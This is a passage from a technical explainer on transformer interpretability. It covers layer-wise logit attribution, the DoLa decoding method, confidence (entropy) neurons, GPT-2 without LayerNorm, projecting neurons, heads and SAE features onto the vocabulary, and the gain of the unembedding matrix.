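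When the scale does vary, each method measures something different. The projected delta measures how much of the real final lead comes from the layer's vector. Removal measures how the final lead would change if that vector were missing and the other layers' outputs stayed the same. The difference of lens readings compares two shortened models, one that stops just before the layer and one that stops just after it. That comparison is useful for studying how a prediction develops with depth, but −1.61 is a poor estimate of what layer 1 contributed to the real output, since the real model doesn't stop at either point.

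### DoLa, a decoding method built on the difference

The best-known practical use of differences between layers' readings is a method for choosing the next token, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed in *DoLa* to make language models state fewer falsehoods. They reasoned that a plausible but wrong answer often scores well from early on, while the correct answer gains in the later layers. In their example, "Seattle" keeps a similar probability throughout, while "Olympia", the actual capital of Washington State, rises towards the end, so rewarding the rise should favour "Olympia".

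At each step, DoLa turns the states after a set of earlier layers into probabilities with the model's own output head. It picks the early layer $M$ whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, by a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It then scores each token $v$ by

$$F(v) = \log\frac{q_L(v)}{q_M(v)} ,$$

where $q_L$ and $q_M$ are the final and early probabilities, and a softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability are excluded, because the ratio can be large for a token that both layers consider absurd.

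Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, $F$ is the final logit minus the early logit. DoLa therefore adds up the lens differences of all the layers after $M$, including their effect on the scale. In our example, the embedding's probabilities differ most from the final ones, so DoLa would contrast the final state with the embedding. A's lead becomes 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, and DoLa gives B a probability of 0.69. Yet with a frozen scale, the two layers together add 0.8 to A's lead, so DoLa penalises A for a lead that shrank mainly because the stream grew longer.

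Chuang and colleagues tested the method on the original LLaMA models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of probability on true answers (MC2) from 40.6% to 63.8%. It also raised accuracy at picking the single best answer (MC1) from 25.6% to 32.2%, but slightly lowered that accuracy for the 33-billion-parameter model.

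Most other models have not shown comparable gains. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from several families. It also found that the original multiple-choice scoring used $F$ as a log-probability without applying the softmax, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. With the softmax, LLaMA 7B still improved on MC2, but only from 41% to 52%, and Pythia 6.9B improved from 37% to 52%. Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo did not improve, and Qwen 2 72B dropped from 63% to 46%.

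Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so a reading from an earlier layer does little to distinguish them.

*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival method, reports another weakness in DoLa. On 1,000 trivia prompts, DoLa's early readings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and its maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76. Subtracting such a flat reading lowers or raises every token's score by almost the same amount, so DoLa would choose nearly the same tokens as the unmodified model. Yu and colleagues attribute the flatness to the missing later layers,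 which normally sharpen the prediction. The early state's scale could also contribute, because without the final normalisation a short vector gives flat probabilities whatever its direction. Chuang and colleagues don't specify whether they apply that normalisation to the early state.

Later tests have also been discouraging. *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (2024) reports that DoLa works poorly on tasks in languages other than English. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 configurations of this kind of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among the settings that preserved at least 97% of the correct answers, the best fixed only two to four more errors than it introduced. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using attention to choose a better early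 layer, but the contrast would still mix what the later layers added with how they changed the scale.

### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the scale. If the example model has a third coordinate that $W_U$ ignores, the row for A becomes (1, 0, 0) and the other two rows also end in zero. The final state (7, 1, 0) has a scale of 4.08 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. A neuron that writes (0, 0, 10) has a projected score of zero for every token, but it raises the scale to 7.07. The model still predicts A, but with less confidence, as the probabilities become 0.65, 0.28 and 0.08.

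*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that trained models contain neurons that write long vectors but give nearly every token the same projected score. These are now called entropy neurons or confidence neurons. Earlier work had noticed them in GPT-2's last MLP, where it was odd that the model kept them because training penalises large weights.

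The researchers tested each neuron by replacing its activation with its average over many texts and measuring the change in the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. They did this twice, first letting the final normalisation recompute its divisor and then holding the divisor at its original value. The neurons are in the last layer, so no later layers can respond to the replacement, and any gap between the two results comes from the change in the divisor.

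Holding the normalisation divisor fixed did not significantly change the measured effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons it made a large difference, in some cases removing most of the effect. Across the strongest entropy neurons, the divisor accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

These neurons write almost entirely in directions where even a long vector, once multiplied by $W_U$, hardly changes any logit. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768 dimensions. A ranked list of top tokens for one of these neurons would look like noise, and a reader could easily mistake the neuron for one that does nothing.

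One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer, seems to hedge against confident mistakes. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident that the next token will match the earlier copy, and this neuron becomes more active. Stolfo and colleagues duplicated 100-token passages and, during the second copy, capped the neuron's activation at its average during the first copy. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In naturally occurring repeats, which were much shorter, it fell by up to 20%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents some very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

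The same study also found "token frequency neurons", which control confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This effect goes through the logits, so projecting the neurons' output onto the vocabulary does reveal it.

It is less clear how much of a model's behaviour entropy neurons explain. Chat models often differ in confidence from the base models they were trained from, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights, and concluded that they cannot explain the difference. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons has more effect than ablating random sets of neurons on whether a model answers from the prompt or from stored knowledge. In a model with RMSNorm and no output bias, rescaling alone can't change how the tokens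 are ranked, so this result suggests that the neurons' small direct effects sometimes matter too.

### GPT-2 without normalisation

Removing the scale is another way to find out what it does. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaces the divisor in each LayerNorm of trained GPT-2 models with a constant, the average standard deviation at that point in the network. The other steps of LayerNorm could stay.

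Replacing every divisor at once ruins the model, so the researchers replaced them one by one while continuing to train it. They started with the MLP inputs, then did the attention inputs, and ended with the final normalisation. They also added a penalty that encouraged the final state to have a similar standard deviation at every position. GPT-2 Small needed 300 training steps in total, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version, needed 800.

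The table gives the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, the dataset used for the extra training.

| Model | Original | Retrained with LayerNorm | Retrained without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The models without LayerNorm beat the originals here only because they had extra training on this kind of text. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and against it, removing LayerNorm raises the loss by between 0.014 and 0.067. GPT-2 XL's increase of 0.025 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 2.5% lower in relative terms. Training for longer did not close the gap.

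On an unfiltered sample of the Pile, a more varied dataset, the modified GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. Three texts out of about 10,000 caused the high average. They contained characters or character sequences missing from OpenWebText, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that reaches $W_U$, and so limits the logits, but dividing by a constant does not.

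The researchers then measured how much direct logit attribution differs from the effect of removing a component and renormalising. They used the correct token's logit and tested every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In a model retrained with LayerNorm, it was 58%. In the model without LayerNorm, it was zero, which follows from the algebra.

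An error of 49% makes small differences between heads untrustworthy. This figure may overstate the problem for logit differences, though, because a change of scale also moves the part of the logits that all tokens share, which doesn't affect the differences. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* counts the change in the final scale as part of the "direct effect", while Stolfo and colleagues exclude it by holding the scale fixed. By their definition, the frozen-scale projection would give the direct effect on the logits exactly, even in an ordinary GPT-2.

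As expected, the confidence neurons stopped working in the version without LayerNorm. The researchers identified the same three top confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium and in both retrained versions. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages increased the loss in the original model but did not change it in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from roughly 0.02 to 0.034. The researchers suspect that the neurons' failure explains only part of the overconfidence.

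Attributions that are exact in the modified model are not exact for the original, because the extra training changes how the model works internally. For example, the vector at the first position grows to almost ten times the length of the others in the original GPT-2 Medium, but not in the modified model. Removing LayerNorm also didn't make attribution patching more accurate in GPT-2 Small. This method estimates effects through later layers, using gradients to approximate what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. Its errors probably come from the other nonlinearities in the attention blocks and MLPs.

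## Splitting a layer's addition into attention heads and neurons

A layer delta is a sum of smaller vectors, so with the scale frozen, we can split its score for a token the same way we split the final logit among layers. The MLP output divides into one term per neuron. The attention output divides into one term per head, and each head's term divides into one term per position that the head reads from. The split is exact at every level. In the MLP, the individual neurons' terms are easier to interpret than their sum.

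### One term per neuron

Each number between an MLP's two matrix multiplications belongs to one neuron. Let $x$ be the normalised copy of the stream that the MLP reads, $k_i$ the vector of weights that neuron $i$ applies to it, and $v_i$ the vector of weights with which the neuron writes to the stream. The neuron's activation is $g_i = f(k_i \cdot x + c_i)$, where $f$ is the MLP's nonlinear function, and the output of the whole MLP is

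$$m_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, v_i + b .$$

The biases $c_i$ and $b$ are fixed, and many models leave them out. The number of neurons $n$ is typically four times the width of the stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Researchers call $v_i$ a value vector, by analogy with a lookup table. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) developed this analogy and conjectured that each key $k_i$ matches a pattern in the text, and that the corresponding value represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

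Write $u_w$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $w$, with the final gain folded in. In a model with RMSNorm, neuron $i$ contributes

$$\frac{g_i}{s}\,(u_w \cdot v_i)$$

to the token's logit. With LayerNorm we also subtract the mean of $v_i$ from its entries. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so every neuron has one fixed ranking of the vocabulary, which we can compute without running the model. The input determines only $g_i$, which sets the size of the push and its sign.

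A negative activation reverses a neuron's token ranking. GPT-2's activation function allows only small negative values, but many current models use gated MLPs, as Zhang and colleagues note. In a gated MLP, the activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input. It can be strongly positive on one prompt and strongly negative on another, so the bottom of the token list matters as much as the top.

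Suppose layer 2 of the two-dimensional example, which added (4, −1), has an MLP with two neurons and no attention block. The scores below include the division by 5.

| Part | Activation | Value vector | A | B | C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | (2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | (0, −1) | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2 | | | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

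Neuron 2's top token is C, but it contributes more to A's lead over B than neuron 1 does because it lowers B's score. Someone who read only the top of each neuron's token list would wrongly credit neuron 1 with the larger contribution.

### What the top tokens of a neuron have in common

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) ran the main early test of these rankings in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, using two models. WikiLM has 16 layers and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, mostly from Wikipedia articles. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and 50,257 tokens, many of them fragments of words. Together the models have about 100,000 value vectors, so the researchers sampled ten per layer, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2.

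Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector. They marked any pattern that at least four tokens shared, and labelled it as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, for WikiLM only, names. Each vector took them 8.5 minutes on average. In GPT-2, one vector's list contained "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi", and another's consisted of relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose".

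People can find patterns in noise, so the annotators also judged random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. They also judged ten whole MLP outputs per layer. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted some pattern. "Stopwords" here means very common words, such as "the", and punctuation.

| Projected vector | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vector, without stopword patterns | 55.1% | 36.7% |
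| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP output, without stopword patterns | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Whole MLP output, with stopword patterns | 39.4% | 46% |

These figures understate the gap between real and random vectors. The annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns in WikiLM's random vectors, only names. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the top tokens of real value vectors fitted a semantic pattern, compared with 4% for random ones. Still, 36.7% is 11 of 30 tokens, so most tokens in a typical GPT-2 list have no visible connection. Geva and colleagues think the figures are too low, because recognizing many patterns requires knowledge the annotators may not have had, such as which European villages lie near rivers.

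The researchers projected the vectors without the final normalisation. To check this choice, they compared top-30 token lists with and without it. On average, the tokens shared by both lists made up 64.5% of all tokens on either list, which is about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. The normalisation therefore seldom changes a neuron's theme, but it changes enough of the list that the exact order is not very reliable.

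### Scores add up, but rankings don't

Geva and colleagues concluded that the projection of a whole MLP output is "not interpretable", although many of the vectors that add up to it are. A small example with three neurons and four tokens shows how this can happen.

| | dog | coffee | Monday | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1.5 |
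| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

Each neuron scores one token well above the rest, but their sum ranks "the" first, even though it tops none of the three lists. The neurons' scores for content words largely cancel, while their small positive scores for "the" add up. A similar effect may explain the stopwords in GPT-2, where stopword patterns covered 34.2% of the top tokens of whole MLP outputs, about three quarters of the tokens that fitted any pattern.

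A real layer adds up thousands of such vectors. Geva and colleagues measured each neuron's share of the output by the length of its contribution, $|g_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the ten largest contributions typically made up about 5% of the total length, and just over 10% in some layers, so examining only those ten neurons would miss most of the total.

The whole output is still worth measuring when its ranking is unreadable, because it is what the model actually adds to the stream, and its scores are exact. A readable neuron may have little net effect because other neurons in the same layer offset it. In the example, neuron 1 raises "dog" by 3, but the layer raises it by only 1. Geva and colleagues point out that combinations of value vectors may have meanings of their own, which reading neurons one at a time would miss.

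The way one picks neurons to inspect also matters. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows the ten neurons with the highest activations in each layer, along with their top tokens, and lets the user switch off or amplify any of them. Ranking by activation ignores the length of each neuron's value vector, while the length of a neuron's contribution leaves out its direction. To explain why a model preferred one token to another, it makes more sense to rank neurons by their contribution to the difference between the two tokens' logits, which also identifies neurons that lower the other token's logit.

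### Promotion and suppression

Neurons can move a token to the top of the prediction by raising its score or by lowering the scores of other tokens. Geva and colleagues studied which mechanism dominates, using WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples from Wikipedia. They examined two kinds of event. In a saturation event, an MLP layer moves the model's eventual prediction to first place, where it stays until the last layer. In an elimination event, the leading token loses first place and drops further than at any other MLP layer. For each event, they recorded the scores that the layer's ten largest contributions gave to the token.

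| Model and event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

A few neurons strongly raise the scores of tokens that move to the top of the ranking, while tokens that drop from the top receive increases and decreases of similar size, which nearly cancel. Geva and colleagues infer that tokens drop mostly because others overtake them, and that MLPs build predictions more by promoting tokens than by eliminating them.

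Only differences between tokens' scores affect the prediction, so a neuron that gives a token a score near zero could still lower that token's probability if it gives competing tokens positive scores. Their analysis treats any raw score above zero as raising the token's probability. The contrast between the two events is better evidence than the sign of any one score. The analysis also leaves out attention and all but ten neurons per layer.

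The pattern fails near the end of both models, where some neurons sharply lower the leading token's score. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain part of this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They projected the value vectors of five 24-layer GPT-2 models, trained from different random starting points, onto the vocabulary and looked at the shape of each neuron's score distribution.

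Kurtosis and skew describe the shape of a neuron's scores across the vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when most scores sit close together and a few lie far away. Skew is positive when the outliers lie above the rest and negative when they lie below. A *prediction neuron* has high kurtosis and positive skew because it raises the scores of a few tokens and leaves the others nearly unchanged. One such neuron raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which usually denote years. A *suppression neuron* has high kurtosis and negative skew, such as one that lowers tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A *partition neuron* splits the vocabulary in two, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't.

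Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but in the last few layers suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. This pattern appeared in all five versions of GPT-2 and largely held in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, so weight tying can't be the cause. Gurnee and colleagues therefore revised the earlier conclusion to say that late MLP layers build predictions by suppressing tokens as well as promoting them.

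Suppression neurons are most active when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years fires far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens together give a better-calibrated estimate than any single neuron could. Someone who saw only the texts that activate this neuron would probably conclude that it predicts years. Projecting its value vector onto the vocabulary shows that it lowers their scores instead.

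Geva and colleagues also used token lists to make GPT-2's output less toxic. They searched the lists for words such as "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes, picked ten value vectors, and fixed their activations at 3 while the model generated text. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. A filter that blocked a list of words reduced it to 46.9%, and a method that lowers the scores of undesirable tokens reduced it to 37.2%. The intervention made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 21.7 to 25.3.

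Ten other vectors, selected by an automatic toxicity rating of their top tokens, lowered the share only to 52.7%. Switching on ten vectors with harmless words is therefore not enough, and the theme of the list seems to matter. The result shows that a token list can predict what happens when a neuron is forced to be active. But the experiment doesn't measure how much the neuron contributes to predictions on normal text, where its activation may be near zero, and the measured effect includes how later layers responded.

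### One term per head and source position

Attention splits along two lines at once. Let $t$ be the current position, $j$ an earlier or equal position, and $x_j$ the normalised stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer. Each head $h$ computes a weight $\alpha^h_{tj}$ for every position $j$, and the weights of one head sum to 1. It also has a value matrix $W_V^h$, which compresses $x_j$ to a short vector, and an output matrix $W_O^h$, which expands the result to the full width. The attention output is

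$$a_\ell = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le t} \alpha^h_{tj}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j + b .$$

Every term in the double sum is a vector of the same length as the sum itself, so we can project it onto the vocabulary in the same way. We can then calculate how much a particular head at a particular layer added to the score of "trumpet" through what it read from the position of "Davis".

A head has no fixed token ranking because it writes a transformed copy of whatever it reads. For example, a head that copies names writes something close to "Mary" in one prompt and "John" in another. The matrix $W_O^h W_V^h$ is fixed, but we need to apply it to an input to get a list of tokens.

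The split by position also treats the attention weights as fixed, much as direct logit attribution treats the scale. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions, removing one raises its weight on the other from 0.5 to 1. A position's projected term leaves out that effect and the position's role in determining the weights.

### Reading weights without running the model

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea of a fixed ranking from value vectors to all the weights of a transformer. For a head, they ask what it would write if it read from a position that contained nothing but the embedding of token $i$. With $e_i$ for that embedding, the score for output token $w$ is

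$$S^h_{iw} = u_w \cdot \big(W_O^h W_V^h\, e_i\big) .$$

This gives a table with one number for every pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion per head with GPT-2's vocabulary. The largest entries show which input tokens the head would turn into which output tokens. A similar table for the matrices that determine the attention weights shows which tokens attend to which. For neurons, Dar and colleagues project the keys $k_i$ as well as the value vectors.

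Treating the tables as an exact rewriting of the model requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, so that vectors can be converted to token scores and back without loss. An exact inverse exists, but people can read only the first few dozen entries of a list, and with the exact inverse those entries represent the vector poorly. Dar and colleagues therefore use the transpose of the embedding matrix as an approximation. They also leave out biases and LayerNorm, arguing that normalisation changes only a vector's length. Dividing by LayerNorm's divisor does change only the length, but multiplying by its gain can also change the vector's direction.

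In a 24-layer GPT-2, inspecting the top 50 pairs for a few heads showed that some specialised in gender, geography, spelling or parts of words. These heads were hand-picked from the model's 384, so we don't know how many of the 384 are readable.

Dar and colleagues compared the top 100 tokens of each neuron's key with the top 100 of its value vector, and only about 5% of neurons had an overlap of at least 15%. In the clearest of these, both lists concern the same topic, such as months or organs. For the other 95%, the tokens a neuron responds to, as far as the projection reveals them, mostly differ from the tokens it promotes.

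In another experiment, they fine-tuned the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the change in each weight onto the vocabulary. Many of the changes pointed to words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but only in the weights that read from the stream, not in the MLP value vectors and attention output matrices, which write to it. This is odd because the writing weights contribute directly to the logits, so one would most expect to find vocabulary there.

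Dar and colleagues compared whole models in two tests. First, they matched layers of separately trained BERT models by their projected weights. This mostly paired corresponding layers, while matching by raw weights gave apparently random pairs. They also passed the internal states of one GPT-2 model into a fine-tuned classifier built on another, using only the two models' embedding matrices to convert them. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Token scores evidently capture something that different models share, but the conversion loses a lot of information.

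Another weakness of the head tables is that they assume the source position holds only a token embedding, which is roughly true in the first layer. By the middle of the network, the residual stream at "Davis" also contains whatever earlier layers added there, and a head may read that instead.

### Tracing contributions back to the input

The same mixing makes it harder to tell from the position split which words of the prompt produced the prediction. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) propose two methods for this in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. The simpler one, Logit, assumes that each position keeps representing its own token. For each position, it sums what attention in every layer added to a candidate next token's logit by reading from that position.

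The second method, ALTI-Logit, estimates how much each input token contributes to every intermediate vector. It approximates each vector as a weighted average of the vectors one layer below, with weights that sum to 1, and multiplies these weights across layers. In the paper's example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, so its contribution to the logit is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

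In the earlier example about the Impressionists, GPT-2 Small's logit for "has" is 3.1 higher than its logit for "have". ALTI-Logit attributes the choice to "report", the noun the verb must agree with. Three standard methods, two based on gradients and one on deleting words, do not single out "report" and disagree with each other.

Ferrando and colleagues repeated the comparison on sets of sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should decide the continuation. Both of their methods ranked that word higher than the alternative methods did, in models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. ALTI-Logit outperformed Logit mainly when the deciding word was far from the prediction. The test assumes that a model that gets the grammar right does so by using that word, which is plausible but not certain. Both methods trace only the attention outputs back to input words, and leave the MLP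 outputs as separate contributions to the logits.

### Projecting sparse features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, is that models represent more features than they have neurons, by storing them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector $y$ from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time:

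$$y = \sum_j a_j f_j + b + \varepsilon .$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is its activation, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Like a neuron's contribution, a feature's contribution is a fixed vector times a number that depends on the input, so the feature also has a fixed token ranking. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, uses these rankings to check whether features for topic, formality and sentiment have coherent top tokens.

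To split a layer delta with an SAE, we need an SAE that reconstructs the layer's output, because the features of a residual-stream SAE describe the running total. The features' contributions add up to the delta's score only if we include the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ as a separate term. Splitting the delta into neurons leaves no such error, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that SAE features may be only slightly easier to interpret than neurons.

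### Do token lists describe what a unit does?

Geva and colleagues asked whether people could find a theme in a token list. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a theme describes the unit's behaviour, using thousands of SAE features and MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2B and two versions of Llama-3.1 8B.

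They gave the top and bottom 50 tokens of each unit to a language model, which wrote a description. For comparison, the same model wrote descriptions from texts that strongly activate the unit, which is the more common method. Every description then went through two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the description, and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average.
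- **Output test.** The researchers forced the unit to a high activation while the model wrote text, and did the same with two other units. A judge model had to pick out the right set of texts from the description, which it would manage a third of the time by guessing.

Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, and descriptions from token lists generally did better on the output test. Combining both sources usually worked best. This is consistent with the mathematics: token lists mainly describe what a unit promotes, and only indirectly what it responds to. One feature in the study is active in texts about business competition, while its token list is about war. It seems to supply the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description alone would reveal.

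Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the token list gave a broader version of the same concept, and for 13% they had no clear relation. The sample contained only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs may be more common among features in general.

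On the output test, the best scores for units in MLP layers were 45 to 50%, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream, possibly because each MLP changes the stream only slightly, which makes its units harder to use for steering. Token lists also did worse on this test in early layers and improved with depth. The test measures a unit's total effect, including how later layers respond to the forced activation, and an early unit has many more layers between its output and the logits.

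The lists also helped activate "dead" features, which had never responded to any text in a large reference dataset. For each of 1,850 such features in Gemma, the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts based on its output tokens and descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of those in MLP layers. With so many attempts, the lists may have contributed little to some of the successes, but in most successful cases a single token from the lists was enough.

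A list of tokens can't describe a unit whose role isn't expressible in tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention features that track position in the text as a likely failure. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gives a rough estimate of how many units token lists fail to describe. He trained a transformer whose MLP units are designed to be either clearly on or clearly off, and 78% of their inputs became selective detectors that respond to context. He could match only about half to a category of tokens by what they write, even with a learned correction for each layer. The rest mostly carried abstract concepts through the middle of the network. The architecture is unusual and the result comes from a single preprint, so the proportion may differ in ordinary models.

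## Why a layer's addition need not point toward any token

Even when a delta's top tokens have nothing in common, the delta almost always lies in "embedding space" in the literal sense, the space spanned by the token vectors. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the unembedding matrix of Llama-2 70B has rank 8,192, equal to the number of dimensions in its residual stream. The model's 32,000 token vectors therefore span the whole stream, and any vector in it, even random noise, is a weighted sum of them.

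### Every delta has top tokens

With a matrix like this, only the zero vector scores zero for every token. LayerNorm adds one exception, because a delta with the same entry in every coordinate disappears when we subtract the mean. Any other delta gives scores that we can sort, and some token will come first.

That token's score will usually be well above average. If the scores of 50,000 tokens were independent draws from a normal distribution, we would expect the highest to be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. Real scores aren't independent, because related words tend to have similar vectors. A random vector that gives "Monday" a high score will probably give "Tuesday" one as well, which may be why Geva and colleagues' annotators found some patterns even in random vectors.

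Someone who says that a delta isn't in embedding space could mean any of four things:

- The unembedding matrix barely responds to the delta's direction, so all the scores are small.
- The delta moves many tokens' scores by moderate amounts and doesn't single out any of them.
- The delta holds information in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding matrix can't.
- The delta raises every token's score by the same amount, which the softmax ignores.

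Several of these can be true of the same delta.

### Gain

The singular value decomposition measures how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to each direction. Let $W$ be the unembedding matrix with the final normalisation's weights $\gamma$ folded in and the average row subtracted, so that the scores come out centred. We can write it as

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^\top .$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. Each $a_i$ is also a unit vector, with one entry per token, and describes how much a delta along $v_i$ changes each token's score relative to the others. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the direction's gain, meaning that a delta of length 1 along $v_i$ produces a vector of scores of length $\sigma_i$. This gain is different from the normalisation's learned gain $\gamma$.

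Suppose a matrix has a gain of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and a delta has length 1 along the first and 5 along the second. The two parts of the delta produce score vectors of length 10 and 0.5. About 96% of the delta's squared length lies along the low-gain direction, but nearly all of its effect on the scores comes from the high-gain direction. The table gives possible scores for a vocabulary of four tokens. Its last row adds a third direction, along which all four token vectors have a coordinate of 3.

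| Part of the delta | cup | glass | Monday | seven | Length of score vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, gain 10 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 10 |
| Length 5, gain 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Length 5, shared direction | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The shared direction has the largest scores in the table but no effect on the probabilities. Centring turns its row into zeros. Without centring, the decomposition would give the direction a gain of 6 and rank it among the most important.

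The delta in the row with a gain of 10 has large scores but doesn't point toward any one token, because it favours "cup" and "glass" equally. In a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a delta could raise half of the scores by 0.5 and lower the rest by the same amount. Its score vector would have a length of about 112, but its top ten tokens would be an arbitrary ten of the 25,000 it raised. The partition neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, such as one that raises tokens beginning with a space, do roughly this. We have to look at the distribution of all the scores to recognise such a delta, because the top of the list will look random.

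Low gain is probably not the usual reason for an unreadable list, because few directions have very low gain. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) decomposes the uncentred unembedding matrix of Llama-2 13B and finds one very large singular value, which mostly reflects token frequency, followed by a long tail that drops only at the end. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues place the drop around the 755th of 768 singular values, so only about a dozen directions, the ones confidence neurons use, have very low gain. A delta spread evenly over all directions would have very little of its length in those few, but some deltas are concentrated there, and for them low gain matters.

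### Small scores can decide between likely tokens

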